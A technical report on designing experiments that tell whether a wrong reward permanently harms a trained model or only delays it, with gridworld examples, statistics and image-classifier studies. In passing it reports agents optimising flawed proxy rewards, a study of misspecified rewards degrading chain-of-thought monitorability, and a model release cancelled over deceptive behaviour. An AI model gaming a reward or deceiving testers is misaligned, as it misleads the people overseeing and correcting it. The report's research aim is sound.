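# Testing whether a wrong reward does lasting damage: corrected, from-scratch and never-misspecified training runs compared

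## What a misspecified reward is and how lasting damage differs from delay

A reward is misspecified when its optimum differs from what the designers of a machine learning system intended. Designers often notice the mistake only after a lot of training, then correct the reward and continue. The mistake may only delay the system, which then reaches the performance it would have reached anyway, or it may do lasting damage, leaving the system permanently worse, at least in situations it never met during training. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the corrected system's learning curve alone, because the curve may rise after the correction in either case. They also need other training runs for comparison, since the curve does not show how the system would have performed without the mistake.

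### Rewards, policies and proxies

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent (a program that makes decisions) observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard problem as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the total reward from a given state onwards, often with later rewards counting for less. The designer's purpose enters this procedure only through the reward, so if the reward is wrong, a better training algorithm produces the wrong behaviour more reliably.

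As early as December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* listed misspecified reward functions among the surprising ways reinforcement learning can break. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gave the usual explanation, which is that real tasks involve many wishes, some of them conflicting, so designers use a proxy reward that is easier to measure or optimise than the true one. In the paper's traffic example, a city wants short commutes, and gentle acceleration to limit emissions. A designer may include both but give acceleration too little weight (misweighting), substitute average vehicle speed for commute time (ontological misspecification), or monitor speed only on highways and so push congestion into local streets (misspecification of scope).

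With language models, the reward often comes from an automatic check, which can be incomplete. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, built pairs of true and misspecified rewards for the same task. In their coding task, the true reward is 1 if a program passes every test case, and the misspecified reward is 1 if it passes at least one test and fails at least one. In another task, the prompt sets a word limit, and the misspecified reward is 1 only for answers that exceed it. These errors are cruder than most that a company would make by accident, but the experimenter knows the true reward exactly, which is necessary for studying the effects of correcting the reward.

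### A gridworld in which the pit is optimal

A small example from *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), which presents a browser tool for teaching reinforcement learning, illustrates the definition. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a five-by-five grid, and the goal is in the bottom-right corner. Two cells are walls and two are pits. Reaching the goal gives +10 and falling into a pit gives −10, and either ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.1. The shortest safe route takes eight steps. With the tool's default discount, which reduces a reward's value by 5 per cent for each step of delay, the start cell is worth 6.38 to an agent that acts optimally.

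Jueng then changed the pit reward from −10 to +20. The nearest pit is four steps from the start, so under the best policy the agent now walks straight into it, and the start cell has a value of 16.86. The learning algorithm, Q-learning, found this policy in all ten runs, each with a different random seed, so the agent learned correctly from a reward that no longer matched the exercise's intention.

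A pit reward of +5 produced the same behaviour, again in ten runs out of ten, but for a different reason. Jueng computed the optimal policy exactly and found that it still goes to the goal, because a trip to the pit is worth only about 4.0. The pit becomes the better destination only when its reward exceeds 7.774. A reward of +5 is therefore odd but not misspecified in the sense used here, because its optimal policy is still the intended one. The agents ended in the pit because it is nearby and ends the episode early, so they rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. Jueng reports first mistaking this failure of exploration for an agent exploiting a bad reward, since the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

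Jueng did not test what would happen if the designer changed the pit's reward back from +20 to −10 and let the same agent go on learning, but part of the outcome can be calculated. Q-learning in this tool keeps a table with one entry for each move in each cell, which estimates the return that follows. At the default learning rate, each fall into the pit shifts the entry for that move 30 per cent of the way towards the reward received. An entry of 20 would fall to 11, then 4.7, then 0.3, and would turn negative only on the fourth fall, at −2.8. An agent that starts with an empty table gets to −3 after one fall. The corrected agent also has to lower the inflated entries for the cells leading up to the pit.

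The correction therefore takes time, but in a table the mistake should do no lasting damage. New experience can overwrite every entry, and as long as the agent keeps trying every move in every cell, the entries end up where they would have been without the mistake. The same reasoning doesn't carry over to a neural network, because it uses the same weights for many situations.

### Training score and held-out score

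Jueng's grid has a single layout, so an agent that does well on it may have learned only one route. To find out whether a policy copes with new situations, researchers train it on some levels of a game and test it on others. In Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels, the standard procedure is to train on a fixed set of 200 levels and then measure performance on the full range of levels the game can generate. The training score is the agent's performance on the levels it practised on, and the held-out score is its performance on levels it has not seen. To judge a correction, researchers must calculate both scores with the correct reward, even while the agent is learning from the wrong one, because otherwise a rising score may only mean that the agent is getting better at the wrong task.

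Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a policy's scores on the training levels and on held-out levels. Kirk and colleagues advise against relying on it alone, since a policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere and so has a gap of about zero. Similarly, a corrected policy could be worse than a control by the same amount on both sets of levels and still have the same gap as the control. The comparison that matters is therefore between the runs' held-out scores.

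A corrected policy might recover on the training levels but not on new ones because its features are still poor. Features are the aspects of the input to which a neural network has become sensitive. The earlier layers compute them from the input, and the last layer turns them into an output. Many different sets of features can support the right actions on 200 training levels. Once the policy acts well on all 200 levels, further training on them does little to replace poor features.

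Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a network whose training data change partway through training tends to reuse the features it already has, which they called legacy features, and to learn fewer new ones. This should do harm when the old features are good enough to keep but worse than those the network would otherwise have learned. The network's internal representation can then be damaged even though its outputs on the training data look sound. Features that are useless for the new data should do no harm, because the network will not reuse them, and neither should features that are already ideal.

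If the gridworld had thousands of layouts and a neural network replaced the table, the wrong reward could do lasting damage. With pits at +20, the network needs features for finding the nearest pit and little else about the map. After the correction, it might keep those features, use them to avoid pits instead, and memorise a route for each training layout. Its training score would be excellent, but on a new layout it would avoid the pits and wander. A network trained to reach the goal from the beginning might instead have learned to follow open paths, which is useful on any layout. This example is hypothetical, but it shows how a mistake that is harmless in a table could last in a network.

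### Continue or start again

After correcting the reward, the designer needs to know whether the policy reaches the held-out performance it would have reached without the misspecification. Reaching it later is delayed convergence, while levelling off below it and staying there is persistent degradation.

What the designer should do with the model depends on whether the wrong reward caused lasting damage or only delay. Continuing from the current state keeps any useful skills the agent learned under the wrong reward, and if the agent is only delayed, extra training will let it catch up. If the damage persists, more training of the same kind is wasted, and it makes sense to return to a state from before the mistake. Starting again can also make sense for an agent that is only delayed, if catching up would take longer than a new run.

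Companies now face such decisions with large language models. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures to a faulty reward signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes removing that signal and filtering creature words out of the training data, but the company's next model, GPT-5.5, had begun training before anyone found the cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward meant to pick out good answers had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and that OpenAI dealt with the leftover habit in its coding tool by adding an instruction not to talk about such creatures. An instruction like this is probably enough to deal with a verbal tic.

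In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model showed more deception in internal tests than its predecessors. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. That sounds more like a return to an earlier starting point than a repair of the finished model, although Engadget does not specify the checkpoint (the saved state of the weights) from which the new training will begin. It is also not established that a misspecified reward caused the deception. Still, a developer choosing between these options would want to know whether a repair can work.

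### Three runs, and two hypotheses about damage

Testing for lasting damage requires three training runs. The corrected run trains first on the misspecified reward and then on the correct one. The from-scratch run starts from the original initialisation and trains on the correct reward for as long as the corrected run does after the switch. The never-misspecified run trains on the correct reward throughout and lasts as long as the entire corrected run.

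Both controls are necessary because the corrected run has had more total training than the from-scratch run, but less training on the correct reward than the never-misspecified run. If the corrected run fell short of the never-misspecified run, the reason might be only lost time. Comparison with the from-scratch run alone would not show how far the corrected policy falls short of what training on the correct reward for the whole budget could have achieved.

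Two hypotheses could explain the results of such a comparison. If the damage is shallow, the wrong reward has changed the policy's behaviour but left the underlying features intact, so brief training on the correct reward restores the behaviour and no final difference remains on held-out tests. If the damage is deep, the features themselves have changed, and the policy stays below the control even after long training on the correct reward. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) describes something like the shallow case in language models, where reinforcement learning on other tasks weakens a model's mathematics and a short refresh restores it. The cause there was competition between tasks, each with its own reward, so the result makes shallow damage plausible but doesn't show that a wrong reward causes the same kind of damage.

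Scores alone do not prove either hypothesis. In reinforcement learning the policy collects its own training data, so a corrected agent may be stuck in old habits, much like Jueng's agents with the pit at +5, which seldom reached the goal. Such an agent could level off below the control even if its features are fine. The training score helps distinguish this problem from legacy features, because an agent that never discovers the goal will usually do badly on the training levels too, whereas legacy features should lower the held-out score but leave the training score high. Scores can also miss lasting changes, since a network may have rearranged its features in ways that do not affect the particular held-out tests. Relearning tests are one way to look for such changes.

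### What "from scratch" means for a pretrained language model

Training a small game-playing agent from scratch means starting from random weights, but this is impractical for a language model. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, and all later training, including reinforcement learning, builds on the result. A network with random weights would output arbitrary symbols and earn a reward so rarely that it would have nothing to learn from. Even a pretrained model can be too weak a starting point. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) attributes unstable reinforcement learning on a base model to the model's poor ability to follow the task, which leads to overwhelmingly low scores, and recommends some training on example answers first. The paper also uses "from scratch" for reinforcement learning that begins directly on the pretrained model, which is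 now common usage.

In this report, a from-scratch run of a language model starts from the same pretrained checkpoint as the corrected run, before either has had any training on the rewards in question. Yan and Hewitt follow this rule, training one model on the misspecified reward and a control on the true reward from the same base model. Because all the runs share any flaws left by pretraining, comparing them detects only the effect of the reward, not those flaws.

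Many publicly available models have already been trained by reinforcement learning on rewards that outsiders cannot inspect. If an experimenter starts from a checkpoint of one of these models, the supposedly clean control may still show the effects of an earlier misspecified reward, possibly one that favoured the behaviour under study. The corrected run and the control would then look alike partly because both began with the same damage. Starting from a checkpoint with no earlier reinforcement learning avoids this, provided the model is competent enough to earn some reward at the start.

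## The three training runs and how they are scored

Let A, B and C be the final held-out scores of the corrected, from-scratch and never-misspecified runs. The corrected run trains on the wrong reward for N_m steps and then on the correct one for N_c steps. The from-scratch run lasts N_c steps, to match the corrected run's second phase, and the never-misspecified run lasts N_m + N_c steps, to match its total. In the running example, N_m is 40 million steps, N_c is 60 million, and the score is the fraction of unseen game levels that the policy completes.

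| Run | Steps on the wrong reward | Steps on the correct reward | Total steps | Final held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 40 million | 60 million | 100 million | A |
| From-scratch | 0 | 60 million | 60 million | B |
| Never-misspecified | 0 | 100 million | 100 million | C |

### Splitting the shortfall

The corrected run will often end below the never-misspecified run. A simple identity splits this shortfall into two parts:

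A − C = (A − B) − (C − B)

C − B is the effect of N_m extra steps of training on the correct reward. A − B is the effect, positive or negative, of training for N_m steps on the wrong reward before training on the correct one. If A and B are both 0.74 and C is 0.80, the corrected run falls short of C by 0.06, all of it due to the missing steps on the correct reward. If A is 0.68 instead, the shortfall is 0.12, and the missing steps account for only half.

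If the corrected run scores below B, the gap can't be due to less training on the correct reward, because both runs had N_c steps on it. If the corrected run's score has also levelled off, so that it is no longer unlearning behaviour from the wrong reward, a score below B is evidence of harm.

The two controls correspond to two ways of counting training time that Taylor and Stone (2009) distinguished in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*. Transfer learning means training on a source task in order to learn a target task faster, and a misspecified reward is in effect an unintended source task. Taylor and Stone's total time scenario counts the time spent on the source task, as a comparison with C does, while their target task time scenario leaves it out, as a comparison with B does. Most of the methods they surveyed ignored time spent on the source task, so those experiments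 have something like a from-scratch control but no never-misspecified one.

### Learning-rate schedules and the number of runs

If nothing in the training procedure depends on the planned length, the from-scratch run does not have to be trained separately. Two control runs with the same initialisation and random seed are identical until the shorter one stops, so B is the score of the never-misspecified run's checkpoint at step N_c. In the example, this reduces the total training from 260 million steps to 200 million.

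The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, often depends on the planned length of the run. Most schedules lower it towards the end so that the weights settle. With a linear decay to zero over 100 million steps, the never-misspecified run still has 40 per cent of its initial rate at step 60 million, whereas a run planned for 60 million steps has reached zero by then. The checkpoint from the longer run would probably score lower than a from-scratch run of 60 million steps, which would make the corrected run look better than it should. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) notes that with linear decay each training duration needs its own run from scratch. The popular cosine schedule has the same problem because, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes, the endpoint affects the learning rate at every step.

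One remedy is the schedule in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final cooldown. The experimenter can branch off the never-misspecified run shortly before step N_c and cool the branch down to obtain B, while the main run continues at the constant rate towards C. *Survey of Optimizers* cautions that the best constant rate may depend on the intended budget.

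The learning-rate schedule can also distort the corrected run. If a single linear decay covers all 100 million steps, the corrected run begins its correct training at 60 per cent of the initial rate, while the from-scratch run begins at the full rate. A low score might then come from smaller updates rather than from the wrong reward. This is a real possibility because Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, closed or narrowed such gaps in image classifiers by raising the rate again at the switch. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes, can also affect the result. Many optimisers keep running averages of recent gradients, and just after the switch those averages still reflect the wrong reward.

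Both problems disappear if all three runs share the same final phase. At the start of its last N_c steps, each run gets a fresh optimiser and the full learning rate, then follows the same schedule to the end. The runs differ only in their weights at the start of this phase, which are trained on the wrong reward in the first run, untrained in the second and trained on the correct reward in the third. However, B may again need its own run. In the example, the never-misspecified run has a reset at step 40 million, so its checkpoint at step 60 million no longer matches a from-scratch run.

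### Recovery steps, savings and the final gap

Taylor and Stone list five measures of transfer. Jumpstart is the improvement in initial score on the target task, and asymptotic performance is the level the learner finally reaches. Total reward is the area under the learning curve, and the transfer ratio compares two such areas. Time to threshold is the amount of training needed to reach a chosen score. They recommend using several measures together because a method can do well on some and poorly on others.

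Jumpstart is the least informative metric for a corrected run because it measures performance before any learning on the correct reward. A policy that has just trained on the wrong reward for 40 million steps may score very badly at that point without any lasting damage.

Recovery steps are the time to threshold, counted from the switch. Write T_A for the corrected run's recovery steps and T_B for the number of steps the from-scratch run needs to reach the same held-out score. Savings are then

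savings = 1 − T_A/T_B.

Suppose the from-scratch run takes 40 million steps. If the corrected run takes 10 million, savings are 0.75. If it also takes 40 million, savings are zero. If it takes 60 million, savings are −0.5, meaning the earlier training slowed the later training.

The idea of savings comes from the psychology of memory, where it means faster relearning of something apparently forgotten. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) traces relearning as a measure of forgetting to Hermann Ebbinghaus and dates its first use on neural networks to 1989. According to *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), some studies compare a learner with its own earlier progress, and others compare it with a model that never had the training in question. The formula above uses the second comparison because a corrected run may have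 made no earlier progress on the correct reward.

A corrected run with high savings can still reach the threshold later than a run that had the correct reward from the beginning. In the example, with savings of 0.75, the corrected run takes 50 million steps in total, 10 million more than the run that was never misspecified. But 40 million of those steps are already done at the moment of the switch. From there, continuing takes 10 million more steps and restarting takes 40 million, so a designer who cares only about reaching the threshold should continue.

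A designer who cares about the best policy obtainable also needs the final held-out gap, the difference between the corrected run and a control once both have levelled off. Taylor and Stone list this comparison as asymptotic performance, and they warn that it can be hard to tell when a learner has converged, or that convergence may take prohibitively long. Recovery steps are available much sooner, but they are not a substitute for the final gap.

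### How a lower ceiling looks like slow learning

Recovery steps appear to measure speed, but they also depend on the level at which the curve will flatten. A simple model of learning shows how strongly. Suppose the held-out score H rises at a rate proportional to the distance it still has to go:

dH/dt = (H∞ − H)/τ

Here H∞ is the ceiling and τ is a time constant, measured in steps. If the score starts at H0, the solution is

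H(t) = H∞ − (H∞ − H0)e^(−t/τ).

After each τ steps, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks to about 37 per cent of what it was. To find the time t* at which the score reaches a threshold θ, set H(t*) = θ and rearrange:

(H∞ − H0)e^(−t*/τ) = H∞ − θ

t* = τ ln[(H∞ − H0)/(H∞ − θ)]

The denominator is the distance between the ceiling and the threshold. When the threshold is just below the ceiling, even a slight drop in the ceiling changes this distance by a large factor.

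Suppose a run starts at a score of 0.20 and the threshold is 0.75. With a ceiling of 0.80, t* is τ ln 12, or 2.49τ. With a ceiling of 0.76, it is τ ln 56, or 4.03τ. The run with the lower ceiling takes 62 per cent longer even though the time constant is the same, so an experimenter who measured only recovery steps would report slower learning. With a ceiling of 0.74, the run never reaches the threshold.

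The starting score matters much less. If the corrected policy starts at 0 instead of 0.20, with the ceiling back at 0.80, t* rises only from 2.49τ to 2.77τ. So in this model, a wrong reward that leaves the policy with a score of 0 at the switch but does no other harm should delay recovery only modestly.

Using several thresholds helps to separate slow learning from a lower ceiling. If the corrected run only learns more slowly, it might take 1.6 times as long as the control to reach every threshold. If instead its ceiling has dropped from 0.80 to 0.76, it takes 14 per cent longer than the control to reach 0.60, 25 per cent longer to reach 0.70 and 62 per cent longer to reach 0.75. A ratio of corrected to control time that grows with the threshold therefore suggests a lower ceiling. Taylor and Stone propose plotting time against threshold because any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary,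 and the only drawback they mention is that the curve does not yield a single number.

The area under the learning curve has the same weakness as a single threshold. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends the area, or the average height of the curve, when the reward an agent earns while learning matters. But a slow corrected run, with the full ceiling of 0.80 and a time constant of 1.6τ, can look almost the same on both measures as a degraded run with a ceiling of 0.76 and the normal time constant. If both start at 0.20, the slow run reaches 0.75 after 3.98τ and the degraded run after 4.03τ, and both average 0.704 over the first 10τ, against 0.740 for the control. Their scores at 10τ do differ, at 0.799 for the slow run and 0.760 for the degraded one. With further training the areas separate too, because the slow run stops losing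 ground to the control, while the degraded run's area falls another 0.04 behind the control's for every τ.

Real learning curves can stall and then jump, or rise slowly for a very long time, so these figures illustrate the problem but would predict a particular run poorly.

### Reading the outcomes

The scores in the next table are invented. In every row, B is 0.78 and C is 0.80.

| A | Corrected run's curve at the end | A − B | A − C | What the result supports | Extension that would check it |
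|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | Still rising | +0.01 | −0.01 | No sign of lasting harm; missing practice may explain the shortfall against C | N_m more correct steps for the corrected run, so that it has had as many as the never-misspecified run |
| 0.79 | Flat | +0.01 | −0.01 | Possibly a slightly lower ceiling, hidden by a head start over the from-scratch run | Longer training for all runs, to see whether the from-scratch run overtakes |
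| 0.72 | Still rising | −0.06 | −0.08 | The wrong reward did harm, but it may be only delay | Correct training until the corrected run levels off |
| 0.72 | Flat | −0.06 | −0.08 | Persistent degradation | Several times N_m more correct steps, with the learning rate raised again in every run |

In the second row, the corrected run beats the from-scratch run (B), but this doesn't prove that the wrong reward did no damage. B was still improving when it stopped, and with a shared schedule, the control (C) shows how well the same learner does with 40 million more steps. The corrected run may have learned useful skills early, such as how to move around, and still have a ceiling slightly below C's. Beating B is therefore weaker evidence of no damage than falling below B is of damage.

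For the case in the third row, the experimenter can roughly forecast the result before running the extension. Under the exponential model, the gains over successive equal stretches of training shrink by a constant factor. If the corrected run gained 0.04 over one stretch of 10 million steps and 0.02 over the next, the later gains should be 0.01, 0.005 and so on, adding up to 0.02. The run would level off at about 0.74, well short of the control. If the last two gains were 0.025 and 0.02, the remaining gains would add up to 0.08, enough to reach 0.80. Small errors in the measured gains can change the forecast substantially, so it can guide the choice of budget but not replace the extension.

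A flat curve can be misleading, because every curve flattens when the learning rate falls to zero, even if the run has plenty left to learn. Resuming such a run is also an unfair way to extend it. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that resuming training after a cosine schedule ends gives worse results than using a schedule of the right length from the start. An extended corrected run might therefore trail a never-misspecified run planned for the longer duration for reasons unrelated to the reward. With a constant rate followed by a cooldown, the experimenter can extend all three runs by returning to the state before the cooldown, training for longer at the constant rate and cooling down again.

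### How many seeds, and how to pair them

Training runs with identical settings but different random seeds usually end with different scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Even with 100 runs, comparing an algorithm with itself could produce a 20 per cent difference in median score. Most studies of deep reinforcement learning at the time used between three and ten runs. A gap of 0.06 between one corrected run and one control is therefore very weak evidence of lasting damage.

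Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for the difference in scores. For results that span many games, they also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes the average more stable, but it could hide lasting damage in corrected runs. If the wrong reward ruins one seed in five and leaves the others intact, most of the ruined runs may fall in the discarded bottom quarter. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest plotting the fraction of runs that score above each level, which would show the ruined runs clearly.

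Pairing seeds can reduce the noise without additional training. For each seed, the experimenter starts all three runs from the same initial weights, calculates A − B and A − C within that seed, and then averages over seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the gain exactly. With n seeds,

Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) Cov,

where Cov is the covariance between the two conditions' scores across seeds. If the two conditions are equally variable and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, as doubling the number of seeds would. In Sharma's economic simulation, which used 22 shared seeds, the correlations lay between 0.68 and 0.99. Without pairing, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of a basic income on wealth inequality ran from −0.097 to 0.018. With pairing it ran from −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero.

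Corrected runs may benefit less from pairing. Sharma's two conditions differed only in whether the simulated government could pay a basic income, while a corrected run has spent millions of steps pursuing a different goal, which could erase much of the similarity that comes from sharing initial weights. If the paired results are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the variance, and with very few seeds it slightly widens the interval because the paired calculation has fewer degrees of freedom. A negative correlation would make pairing worse than using independent seeds. The correlation is worth checking in a small pilot.

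Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random seeds for the agent and the environment. If one seed controls both, two runs will get different starting positions once one of them draws an extra random number. A corrected run has already drawn many random numbers by the time of the switch. Resetting the environment's seed at that point lets the corrected run train on the same sequence of levels that the from-scratch run gets from its first step.

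Patterson and colleagues also suggest plotting the difference between two learning curves, with a confidence interval around it. Here it makes sense to align the curves by steps on the correct reward, so that step zero is the switch for the corrected run and the start of training for the from-scratch run. The difference dips below zero and then returns to it if the wrong reward only delayed learning, but levels off below zero if the degradation is persistent.

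More held-out levels make each run's score more precise, but they do not make up for having too few runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated the common practice of calculating a 95 per cent interval from the test items alone, as if the trained models were fixed. When the variation between seeds was large, the interval contained the true difference only about 53 per cent of the time, no matter how many runs were averaged.

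### Runs that never reach the threshold

Some corrected runs may not reach the threshold before the budget ends. Their recovery steps are right-censored, meaning the experimenter knows only that the number exceeds the cutoff. Suppose six of ten seeds recover after 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 million steps, and the other four have not recovered after 20 million. The average of the six is 7.5 million, but this leaves out the four worst runs. Entering 20 million for each of those gives an average of 12.5 million, which is still too low because they would need more than 20 million steps to recover.

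Researchers who compare the running times of algorithms often face this problem. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) notes that ignoring unfinished runs, or treating them as if they had finished at the cutoff, systematically underestimates the true running time. A common alternative replaces them with ten times the cutoff, which would give 84.5 million in the example, but that figure depends almost entirely on the choice of ten. *Run2Survive* (2020) instead recommends survival analysis, a set of methods that can use the fact that an unfinished run takes longer than the cutoff without assuming how much longer.

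The standard way to estimate the share of runs still unrecovered at each point is the Kaplan–Meier method. When one of n runs still under observation recovers, the estimate falls by 1/n of its current value. In the example, it drops by 0.1 at each recovery and stays at 0.4 from 10 million steps onwards. If a machine failure had stopped one of the four unrecovered runs at 8.5 million steps, the estimate would still be 0.6 after the recovery at 8 million. At 9 million, one of the five remaining runs would recover, lowering the estimate to 0.6 × 4/5 = 0.48, and the recovery at 10 million would lower it to 0.48 × 3/4 = 0.36. Counting the stopped run as never recovering would have given 0.40, and leaving it out would have given 0.33.

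Unlike a program that will certainly finish if left alone, a corrected run with a ceiling below the threshold will never reach it, so the Kaplan–Meier curve may level off above zero. A long flat stretch suggests that some seeds have suffered persistent degradation while others recovered, a difference that averaging the final scores would obscure. If fewer than half the corrected runs recover, the median of T_A is unknown and savings have only an upper limit. For example, with a cutoff of 20 million and a median T_B of 8 million, savings calculated from the medians are below −1.5.

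Noise in the held-out score also affects the number of recovery steps. A noisy curve can cross the threshold before its underlying level does, and more frequent evaluation is likely to make the first such crossing earlier. Requiring a run to stay above the threshold for several consecutive evaluations before counting it as recovered reduces this bias, as long as every run uses the same rule and evaluation interval.

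### Claiming that there is no gap

With three seeds, almost any moderate gap between a corrected run's score and the control's can fail to reach significance, so a non-significant difference does not show that the run has fully recovered. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the alternative, which statisticians first developed to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one. The researcher first fixes a margin, δ, below which a difference would not matter, and may declare the two scores equivalent only if the data rule out differences of δ or more in either direction. At the usual 5 per cent error rate, this means checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

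Suppose δ is 0.02 and the corrected run has levelled off 0.01 below the control. An interval from −0.018 to −0.002 supports practical equivalence, because a gap probably exists but is too small to matter. An interval from −0.04 to 0.02 is inconclusive, because it is compatible with both no gap and a gap twice the margin. A designer who doesn't mind the corrected run outperforming the control can use a one-sided test and check only that the interval stays above −δ.

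Tight margins require many runs. Knopov and Shvai give an approximate formula for the number of runs per condition. For an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero, it is

n ≥ 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores across seeds. They applied it to an earlier comparison of two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, in which the average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. With s = 0.008 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 11 runs, and a correction for small samples raises this to 12. Two runs per method had only about a 3 per cent chance of establishing equivalence. Doubling the margin cuts the requirement to a quarter, although Knopov and Shvai advise at least five runs because the formula is unreliable below that.

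The figure of 12 is very uncertain because it rests on an estimate of s from only four runs. The approximate 95 per cent range for the required number is 4 to 3,542, and a pilot with more seeds would narrow it. Pairing also helps if the seeds correlate, since a correlation of 0.5 roughly halves the required number.

Advice on the number of seeds varies with the kind of comparison. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, showed how to choose the number needed to detect a difference between two algorithms. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, argues for at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment when ranking many algorithms, because intervals from fewer seeds often miss the true value. Comparing three kinds of training run in one environment involves far fewer comparisons and probably needs fewer seeds. Three seeds may be enough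 to show a large gap but are very unlikely to establish that there is none.

The margin should depend on the decision being made. Knopov and Shvai's example used 0.01 because a smaller gain would not have justified adopting the more complicated method. For a corrected model, the natural margin is the smallest improvement that would persuade the developer to pay for a complete new run. Choosing the margin after seeing the scores would defeat its purpose.

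### Checks that keep the comparison fair

Most ways this comparison can go wrong involve a difference between the runs other than the reward. An experimenter can prevent these problems by setting a few rules before training starts.

- All runs get the same optimiser reset and the same learning rate at the start of the final N_c steps. This includes the never-misspecified run, even though its reward does not change at that point.
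- Anything else that changes over the course of training follows the same rule. The most important example is the rate at which an agent tries random actions, because an agent that has stopped exploring by the time of the switch may never discover what the correct reward favours.
- The three runs share one set of held-out levels, and the correct reward determines every score. A separate set serves for choosing settings and deciding when to stop, since a set that guided those choices is no longer unseen.
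- Each run's score comes from the end of training, or from an average over the last few evaluations. Agarwal and colleagues found that taking the best score during training gave results that were not comparable with final scores. It would also favour the longer runs, which have more chances of a lucky evaluation.
- The search for good settings treats the runs equally. If the experimenter tunes the learning rate on the never-misspecified run alone, the corrected run may fall short merely because it needed a different rate. Repeating the comparison at several learning rates shows whether the gap depends on this choice.
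- The results include every seed, even those in which training collapsed, because a collapse may be the damage the experiment is looking for.
- The budget includes an extension for all three runs, long enough for the curves to level off. Patterson and colleagues point out that shortening experiments on Atari games dramatically changes the ranking of algorithms, and a corrected run and its control could change places in the same way.

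## Image classifiers trained first on partial or blurred data

The clearest tests for lasting damage come from image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes. They learn from examples labeled with the right answer (supervised learning), so these experiments involve no reward or exploration. The networks train first on incomplete or degraded images, which stand in for the wrong reward, and then on the full, intact images, which stand in for the correct one. The held-out score is the network's accuracy on test images.

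Behaviour learned from the wrong reward can keep a corrected reinforcement learning agent from collecting useful data, but a classifier's behaviour doesn't affect which data it receives. After the switch, the corrected and from-scratch runs train on the same images, regardless of how well either performs. Any systematic difference between them must come from their weights at the start of that phase or from the training algorithm's settings. Both runs usually reach 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, so if the corrected run does worse on test images, it has learned the task but generalises less well.

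Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers measure training length in epochs, or passes through the training images.

### Half of the data, then all of it

An organisation that keeps collecting data can retrain its model from random weights each time, or it can warm-start, which means continuing from the weights it already has. Warm-starting should save time. In work released in 2019 and presented at NeurIPS in 2020, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams tested whether it also has drawbacks. They trained a network on a random half of CIFAR-10 until it fitted those images, then continued training it on the whole training set. The control started from random weights and trained on the whole set.

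The network was a ResNet, a common type of deep image network. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simple optimiser, the warm-started network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy on test images and the control reached 56.2 per cent. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the figures were 74.4 and 78.0 per cent. The starting point made little difference for logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights and so has no learned features to carry over from the first phase. Its training loss also has no separate low points where the first phase could leave it stuck. In that respect it resembles the table of values in the gridworld.

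The first phase used intact images and correct labels, but fewer of them. A corrected policy might therefore fall short partly because its early experience was narrow, and not only because the reward was wrong. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could add a run that trains for its first N_m steps with the correct reward but on a restricted set of levels.

Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, reproduced the gap with a ResNet-18. They trained it for 350 epochs on half the data, reset the optimiser's statistics, and then trained it for 500 epochs on all the data. The warm-started network did worse with each of four optimisers. With Adam, as few as 5 to 10 epochs on half the data produced a gap, and more epochs made it larger. The network had not yet fitted that half perfectly after so few epochs, so stopping the first phase early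 would not have avoided the harm.

Switching gradually from the half set to the full set did not remove the gap, and neither did making the network deeper or wider. When Berariu and colleagues added the data in more stages, final accuracy fell further. If changing a reward has a similar effect, correcting it several times could do more harm than correcting it once.

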